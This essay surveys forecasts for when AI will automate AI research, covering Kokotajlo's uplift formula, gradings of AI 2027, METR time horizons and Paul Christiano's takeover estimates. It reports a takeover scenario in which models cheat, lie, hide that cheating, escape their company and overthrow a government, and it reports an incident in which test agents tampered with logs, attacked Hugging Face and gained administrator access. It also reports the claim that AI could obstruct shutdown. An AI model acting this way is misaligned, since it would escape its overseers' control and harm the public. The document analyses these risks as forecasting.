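Lifland and colleagues also give a simpler version that a reader can work out by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides. If the extra speed doubles at a steady rate, then

months to AC = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the company reaches an AC, and d is the number of months that each doubling takes.

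In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of u = 2, a doubling time of d = 5 months and a required uplift of U = 20. Extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. Doubling every 5 months, it reaches 16 after 20 months and 19 about a month later. The exact time is 5 × log₂(19), or 21.2 months, which from mid-August 2026 leads to May 2028.

All three numbers are estimates rather than direct measurements. Kokotajlo settled on 2 for u. He treated a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 as something like a lower bound. METR thought its figure was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone should be higher.

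To estimate d, the doubling time of the extra speed from AI, Kokotajlo started from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. Extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, grew 12-fold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the last survey followed an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Correcting for that gave 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor every time, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time.

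The full model's middle estimate for U was 32. The simple version uses a lower value, 20, because a company can automate coding even where AI does the work less efficiently than people.

Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter.

| Present uplift (u) | Doubling time (d) | Uplift at AC (U) | Months | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
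| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The uplift at AC has little effect on the forecast date, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where nobody knows the target. But the present uplift is so uncertain that the date moves by more than two and a half years depending on whether the estimate comes from the survey of Anthropic's employees or the lowest figure in the METR study. The formula also assumes steady growth. Growth could speed up as AI takes over research, an effect the full model includes, or slow down if AI gets better at narrow technical work but remains unreliable. Brendan Halstead, the third author, raises the possibility of a slowdown and thinks that AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment may become what holds coding back.

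### Every revision since December 2025

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now aim to update their forecasts every quarter. These are their revisions up to the end of November 2026.

| Date and source | Forecast | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, AI Futures Project | The new model put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the old one. Median for AC: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 | Mainly a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can automate coding fully |
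| April 2026, AI Futures Project | Median for AC: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030. Medians for TED-AI (able to automate all white-collar work) about 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, also a lower requirement for AC |
| August 2026, Lifland and colleagues | Median for AC: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue; the grading of *AI 2027* |
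| 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028; both if nobody deliberately slows development | Several sources of evidence, above all METR's study of Anthropic |

The December figures reflect a change in the model, whereas in April the forecasters changed their minds in response to news. Kokotajlo had assumed that an AC would need to complete tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Researchers at AI companies also kept saying, in public and in private, that automated research was even closer. The forecasters treated this as modest evidence, since many other researchers expect it later.

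In August the authors made clear that all their forecasts assumed development would go as fast as technically possible. Before then, their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. Part of the difference between an April forecast and an August forecast could therefore come from this difference in assumptions.

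The medians also don't show how unsure the three were. In August Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070, and Halstead's were January 2027 and January 2050. All three took seriously the possibility that AC would arrive within a year, but only Kokotajlo thought a long wait was very unlikely. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which he found too confident and lowered to 60%.

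### Checking AI 2027 against events

Part of Kokotajlo's August forecast came from comparing *AI 2027* with the real world. He writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are following it. If they are, he estimates how fast they are moving relative to the scenario and adjusts the rest of it to match. In their first grading, which covered the predictions for 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. At 75% an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

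They also checked the story itself, and thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had come out very well. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, because as far as they could tell China's government had not merged the country's AI projects. The best Chinese models are about six months behind in the story. The real gap was about four months on the ECI, though they suspected it was larger. They had also predicted that the leading company would by then be able to keep out organised criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. They judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, which one survey suggested had barely changed.

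The average pace of 65% hid large differences between measures. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level. The average came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI does in practice. One of the authors replied that the revenue of the leading AI companies, then at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

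The AI Futures Project also attributed the low uplift score to having started the story with too high an uplift for early 2025. *AI 2027* came out before a METR study found that AI wasn't speeding up experienced programmers as people had assumed. In a discussion under its grading, the project said that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had once thought uplift was at the start of that year. That would put real uplift most of a year behind the story but still growing.

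The grading is useful evidence about where AI stood in 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because that is when AI starts to improve itself in the scenario. Until then, people do most of the research and progress follows familiar trends. Real progress could follow those trends at 75% of the scenario's speed without AI ever reaching the point where it improves itself.

### The November 2026 forecast

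On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and five days later the AI Futures Project responded with new forecasts. The forecasters used METR's estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

From these figures, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives about the same result. METR's central estimate was that scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, a share that was itself a guess, adds 0.72 to the original pace of 1, for a total of 1.72. METR's 95% confidence interval for the growth rate ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so with the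 share fixed at 80%, the speed-up from AI could be anything from 1.4 to 2.4.

The 1.7 figure measures how fast the models get better, while the coding uplift of 2 in Kokotajlo's August calculation measures how fast engineers work. Model progress is much harder to speed up. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that a company would need engineers working ten times as fast to reach 1.7.

The speed-up was far larger than the forecasters had expected. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. It was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although uplift had been well behind the scenario in the earlier gradings. Either AI's contribution grew very suddenly in 2026, or the earlier estimates of it were too low, or the new one is too high.

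The forecasters tried several ways of turning the evidence into a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point gained on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
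| A simple model by Tom Davidson, a researcher on intelligence explosions | Some time in 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that reach a 1.7 times speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four rows agree fairly well, but they aren't independent evidence, because they rely heavily on recent data about Anthropic, much of it from the company's own staff. If Anthropic had an unusually good year for reasons that won't repeat, most of these dates would be too early.

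The February 2027 date needs even more caution. The forecasters got it by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's result, fewer than 4% of those they had already run. This makes sense if the model is sound and the world is on one of its fastest paths, but so few matches may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake and couldn't reach a firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of about 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth since then was less steep in the remaining simulations.

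Lifland changed his forecast more than Kokotajlo did. Lifland's median for an SAR had been around 2030, according to his comments in *Quickly, There's No Time*, while Kokotajlo had already given an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the same post, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He asked why people had needed METR to convince them of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace for months, and whether anyone's forecast should depend so much on a few points on a graph. That's a fair complaint about the forecasters' earlier numbers, though an outside check is a good reason to take a company's claims about itself more seriously. The check was limited, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

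Other evidence points to a slower pace. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research work is much messier than benchmark tasks and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. Using data from inside OpenAI, he finds that between June and October the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027*. The gap between the scenario and real work was therefore widening just as METR was reporting an acceleration. Both findings may be right. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published similar detail, while METR studied only Anthropic. METR also measured how fast test scores were rising, and a model can improve quickly on tests without becoming equally useful for long, poorly defined projects.

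### The debate with Ege Erdil

On 27 November Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In Patel's summary, Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil himself gave 10% to 20% over the next three years, a period that ends in late 2029.

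They disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that a company with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real data could still have an intelligence explosion large enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence is too thin to make it likely.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 also possible. After that he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, as automated researchers fairly quickly fix present weaknesses such as the huge amount of data models need to learn. His argument depends on both the automation and the acceleration. If there were a 75% chance of automated research early enough and a 70% chance that it then led to an explosion in progress in time, the combined chance would be about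 53%. If the second chance were 40%, the combined chance would fall to 30%, which is much closer to Erdil's view.

METR's study bears mostly on the first part, because it is evidence that AI already speeds up research and so that full automation may be near. It is weaker evidence on whether progress would keep accelerating with the same chips, since Anthropic's researchers were still directing the work. In most simulations with Lifland's December 2025 settings, better research taste alone was not enough to keep progress accelerating on the same chips. So someone could accept all of METR's findings and still agree with Erdil.

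Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Those predictions are easy to check but won't do much to settle the argument, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 would also expect both.

Waiting until 2029 would only partly settle whose forecast was better. Kokotajlo put the probability of AI better than any human expert arriving before then at 50%, and Erdil put it at 20%. If it arrives, a listener who had trusted them equally should become about 71% confident that Kokotajlo had the better forecast. If it doesn't, the listener should become about 62% confident that Erdil did. Neither man regarded the gap as huge. Patel had planned the episode as a debate but found that they agreed on more than he expected, including that even the lower probability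 is high enough to require a serious plan.

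## Paul Christiano's forecasts and how they changed

Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that superintelligence might be only a year away, although he had argued for years that AI would change the world gradually. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. There he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026.

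### Gradual or sudden progress

Christiano made his gradual view precise in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds AI that can transform the economy, someone will build slightly worse AI that is already very profitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, disagreed. He thought AI might barely affect the economy until shortly before it could overpower humanity.

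Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in long written exchanges in late 2021 and looked for a nearer event on which their forecasts differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six very hard problems. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

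In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. If Christiano's forecast is taken as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71, both poor because both men thought the event unlikely. Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so a listener who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

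In February 2022, Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The actual result is stronger evidence for the first change than for the second, because AI reached gold sooner than he expected but did so in steps. A Google DeepMind system had earned a silver-medal score in 2024, one point short of gold.

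### The figures from 2022 and 2023

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures most of its energy. He gave a 40% chance by 2040. These dates were for AI having the ability, and construction could take much longer. In early 2022 he had given a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a far less demanding milestone, so his timelines had already shortened before the gold medals.

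His best-known estimates from that period are not tied to a calendar date. In an interview with the Bankless podcast in April 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10% to 20%. He also said the chance of "doom" might approach 50-50 shortly after AI reaches human level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). Later that month he published a post, "My views on 'doom'", that separated the outcomes people were confusing. In it, he estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

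| How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build eventually does | 7% |
| Humanity dies out for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dictatorship | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano put the chance that most humans would die within those ten years at 20%, with 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes. He warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, and that readers should treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures".

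These estimates cover the ten years after someone builds such AI, so they would be the same whether he expected it in 2027 or 2060. The difference between them and his 2026 figures therefore doesn't measure how much more worried he has become.

### His forecasts in autumn 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026. In a statement about the move, he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. OpenAI had predicted that AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast ranged from several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire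 Paul Christiano warns*. That month he also estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo.

Two months later, from 9 to 11 November, he gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto. His opening claim was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He didn't expect them to go that fast, so he hoped the figure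 would be much lower, but he still considered the risk "exceptionally high" given realistic government responses.

He gave shorter-term numbers in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano* on 16 November. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development doesn't slow from its current path. He described an AI takeover within the year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers moved as fast as possible. He spoke as a private citizen in the interview, and only for himself in the lectures.

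It's unclear how far his takeover estimate had risen since September. "More like 10% than 1%" compares orders of magnitude, and the midpoint by ratio is about 3%, so his September figure of 4% would also fit. 24 Канал's *Член совета директоров OpenAI заявляет, что уже через год мы можем оказаться* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the website Futurism, put his one-year estimate at about 20%, which matches neither the September figure nor the interview.

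Dividing his 10% takeover risk by his one-third chance of superintelligence also wouldn't show how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be, because he assumed no slowdown for the one-third but allowed for some precautions in the 10%.

### From automated research to a takeover

Christiano's scenario begins inside an AI company and could play out within 6 to 12 months. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises its later steps, and the lectures explain the earlier ones.

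1. The company automates more and more of its AI research. This starts an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence follows within months.
2. Training rewards models for high scores, and some of them learn to cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better.
3. The company loses control of its AI during the rapid improvement. A swarm of agents takes effective control of the company from inside and copies itself to computers elsewhere.
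4. Billions of copies, more capable than people and much faster, take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet.
5. They overthrow the US government, using their advantages in hacking, persuasion, drones and robots, and the design of new weapons.

Christiano compares this to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, and the agents cheated to get a good score. They tampered with logs, attacked Hugging Face and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the test. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely.

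The incident is strong evidence for the second step and part of the third, because real agents broke out of a test in pursuit of a score. It's much weaker evidence for the last two steps, because defeating a government would require far more ability than cheating in a test, and the two missing elements are what would make AI agents try to do it.

Christiano also thinks shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that enough people would have to agree to switch the systems off, and that the AI could interfere with their attempts to coordinate. People who gave up AI would also be at a disadvantage against rivals who kept using it.

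### Why he thinks it could happen so soon

Christiano's main evidence came from mathematics. In about a month, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of research results, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). Christiano said this would have been a very productive decade of progress. He asked what would happen if machine learning research saw similar progress. It resembles mathematics, and AI companies have much more reason to invest in automating it.

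He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. A mathematician, unlike an AI researcher, can often check a new idea without running an experiment. A burst of progress in mathematics therefore shows that AI can do original technical work, but it is weaker evidence of how fast a company could improve its models.

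He also cited METR's study of Anthropic, and a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety based on freelance jobs of about ten hours each. A year earlier, AI completed fewer than 2% of those jobs acceptably, and he said the figure was now around 40%. In two months he raised his estimated chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the data. That is a fairly modest change, from even odds to about two to one, and it is the right response to evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the acceleration is going to last as if it isn't.

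Christiano accepts that the current pace can't continue forever but sees no evidence that it will slow in the next four years. He told his Toronto audience that any number for takeover is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". He doesn't calculate his dates from a model, so outsiders can't rerun his forecast with different assumptions, as they can with Kokotajlo's.

According to Infobae, Gizmodo raised a suspicion about Christiano's motives, because urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money. Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to stop at that explanation. Christiano's position at OpenAI also gives him a reason to play down the urgency, since he is asking the company he helps oversee to hold back its research.

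### The case for pausing algorithmic progress

Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress, meaning the search for better ways to build and train models, until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. He argues that slowing down now would let a company stop later if it realises, in the middle of an intelligence explosion, that its models are becoming dangerous. A company with poor security would also want to stop, but China may already have stolen its weights or methods, and stopping would leave the same technology in a rival's hands. The company would then feel forced to continue with AI it knew to be dangerous.

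Christiano doesn't think people can count on solving alignment in time. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expects that better tests and fewer opportunities to cheat will help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

This is a good argument for improving security quickly, whether or not his dates are right. The argument for a pause is less complete, partly because accounts differ on when it should end. In Patel's summary, companies could resume once they had secured their weights and secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, takes Christiano to mean that alignment must be ready too, which could take far longer. A company that paused for longer than its lead would also lose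 that lead, unless its rivals paused too or depended on stealing from it.

Patel's later episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil included another objection, that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Waiting for a warning that everyone could see might produce broader and more lasting agreement. Christiano would presumably reply that by then the secrets may be gone.

### If progress has doubled, why is revenue growth slowing?

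Patel objected that AI revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. If models were really becoming more useful twice as fast, he argued, customers should be paying for it. He expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he also says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity at work.

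The objection is close to Christiano's own 2018 argument that very profitable AI would come before AI that could transform the world. In 2026, world output was growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the economic warning he once predicted would almost certainly not have preceded it, and Yudkowsky would have been closer to the truth.

Slower revenue growth is weaker evidence against Christiano's current scenario, because its dangerous steps don't involve customers. His main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development. A company could move chips from serving customers to running research, and its sales would grow more slowly while its models improved faster. Revenue also lags behind a model's abilities when businesses need time to adopt it.

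The objection still has some merit, because research is a job too. If employers are disappointed in models because they can't learn on the job, the same weakness could keep models from replacing researchers. Results in mathematics and on well-defined tests would reveal little about that weakness. If revenue growth kept slowing through 2027 at companies with spare chips, that would be a good reason to lower Christiano's one-third forecast.

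### How his forecast compares with Kokotajlo's

Both men changed their forecasts in November 2026, partly because of METR's study. The forecasts cover different events and periods, although headlines about them sound similar.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | In 2027 | Slightly above 50% | His group's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown | Trends, a simulation and comparison with a written scenario |
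| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% | As above | As above, plus judgement about what follows automation |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | By mid-November 2027 | About one-third | Development doesn't slow | Judgement, with no quantitative model |
| Christiano | AI takeover | By mid-November 2027 | Nearer 10% than 1% | Allows for some precautions | Judgement |

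Much of the gap between Christiano's lower forecast and Kokotajlo's in the table comes from their different deadlines. If Christiano's chance of superintelligence stayed at one-third for each year in which it hadn't yet arrived, the chance of its arriving between mid-November 2026 and the end of 2028, about 2.1 years, would be 1 − (2/3)^2.1, or roughly 58%. That is consistent with Kokotajlo's "higher than 50%". Christiano hasn't given a forecast for this longer period, and his yearly chance could rise or fall, but nothing he has said implies that he and Kokotajlo disagree much about the chance of superintelligence before 2029.

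Christiano's forecast of a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year justifies urgent work on security, but it also means that superintelligence is twice as likely not to arrive in that time. Someone who says "it will happen in 2027" leaves no room for a later date and has no reason to prepare for 2030.

If 2027 ended with no superintelligence and no slowdown, the person who said superintelligence would arrive would have a Brier score of 1 and would have to admit to being wrong. Christiano would score 0.11. A listener who had put equal trust in Christiano and a sceptic who forecast 5% should then lower their confidence in Christiano from 50% to about 41%. He would have more to concede if measurements showed that progress had returned to its earlier pace, because he gave sustained acceleration a two-thirds chance.

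If 2027 passed without superintelligence, Kokotajlo would have to concede more than Christiano. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so his central expectation would be wrong, and the trends he extended would have pointed to too early a date. His forecast for the period before 2029 would still be open. If superintelligence did arrive in 2027, Christiano would have to concede that he had thought it less likely than not, and his forecast would score 0.44.

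Christiano's one-third forecast applies only if companies don't slow down, and he is campaigning for them to do so. He and his critics would need to agree beforehand on what counts as slowing down, including whether a month's pause at one company is enough.

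## What benchmark trends say about the date

Kokotajlo and Christiano both point to how fast AI is improving on tests. Trends on most tests are hard to extrapolate, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly and their scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable. In March 2025 METR avoided this problem by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time each takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* welcomed the idea, but warned that people were wrongly treating the result as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

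### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one task, writing code that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The full instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

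For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

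P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on a 16-hour task, 80% on a 4-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. On a task that takes a working month, or 167 hours, its chance is about 9%.

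A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. On tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

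### The measurements up to November 2026

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a newer set of tasks |

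Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months. That is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. The doubling time depends on where the calculation starts. In its January update, METR (2026) got 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a mistake, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%, but at these speeds a 20% cut moves a projected date by a month or two.

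The uncertainty in each measurement matters more. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to set a firm upper limit. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

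METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set of tasks "nearly saturated". In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said the figures weren't robust.

METR needed harder tasks, and on 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results from a new set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

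This was faster than the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expected. In January 2026 her median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her forecast in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks. If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is at the top of her range, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

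### From 16 hours to a working month

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time needed to reach a longer one is

months = d × log₂(H/h)

where h is the present horizon, H is the target and d is the number of months per doubling. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7. This table counts from April 2026.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
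|---|---|---|
| 89 days (the trend since 2024) | 10 months, February 2027 | 20 months, December 2027 |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months, late May 2027 | 28 months, August 2028 |
| 7 months (roughly the trend from 2019 to 2025) | 24 months, April 2028 | 49 months, May 2030 |

The choice of trend shifts the projected date for tasks that take a working month by more than a year, and for tasks that take a working year by well over two years. All three trends use the same organisation's data and differ only in which models they include.

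The starting point matters just as much. The two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months if each doubling takes four months. The November result reduces this uncertainty. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in April 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in November 2027 if it doubled every seven. So if the trend lasts, AI that completes month-long software tasks about half the time seems likely in 2027.

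A 50% success rate is low for work that nobody will check. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours. If that doubles every four months, AI would first complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in early 2028, eight months later than with 50% reliability. The gap between the two horizons varies by model. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is 3.4 doublings shorter. METR found that both horizons grow at similar rates and expects the same at higher levels of reliability, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks.

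### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the ECI by assuming that each model has one level of general ability and each benchmark has a level of difficulty, then finding the values that best fit all the scores. Epoch can add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy, so the index can still be used to measure progress after METR's tasks are no longer hard enough.

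Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a rise of about five ECI points. At that ratio, the horizon would double every 4.3 months if scores rose by 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if they rose by 16.4.

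These figures fit the four-month trend better than the 89-day or seven-month trend. They aren't fully independent evidence, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own measurements. Under that rule, going from a 4-hour to a 167-hour horizon at 80% reliability takes about 27 points. Counting from April 2026, AI would reach the 167-hour horizon between December 2027 and March 2028.

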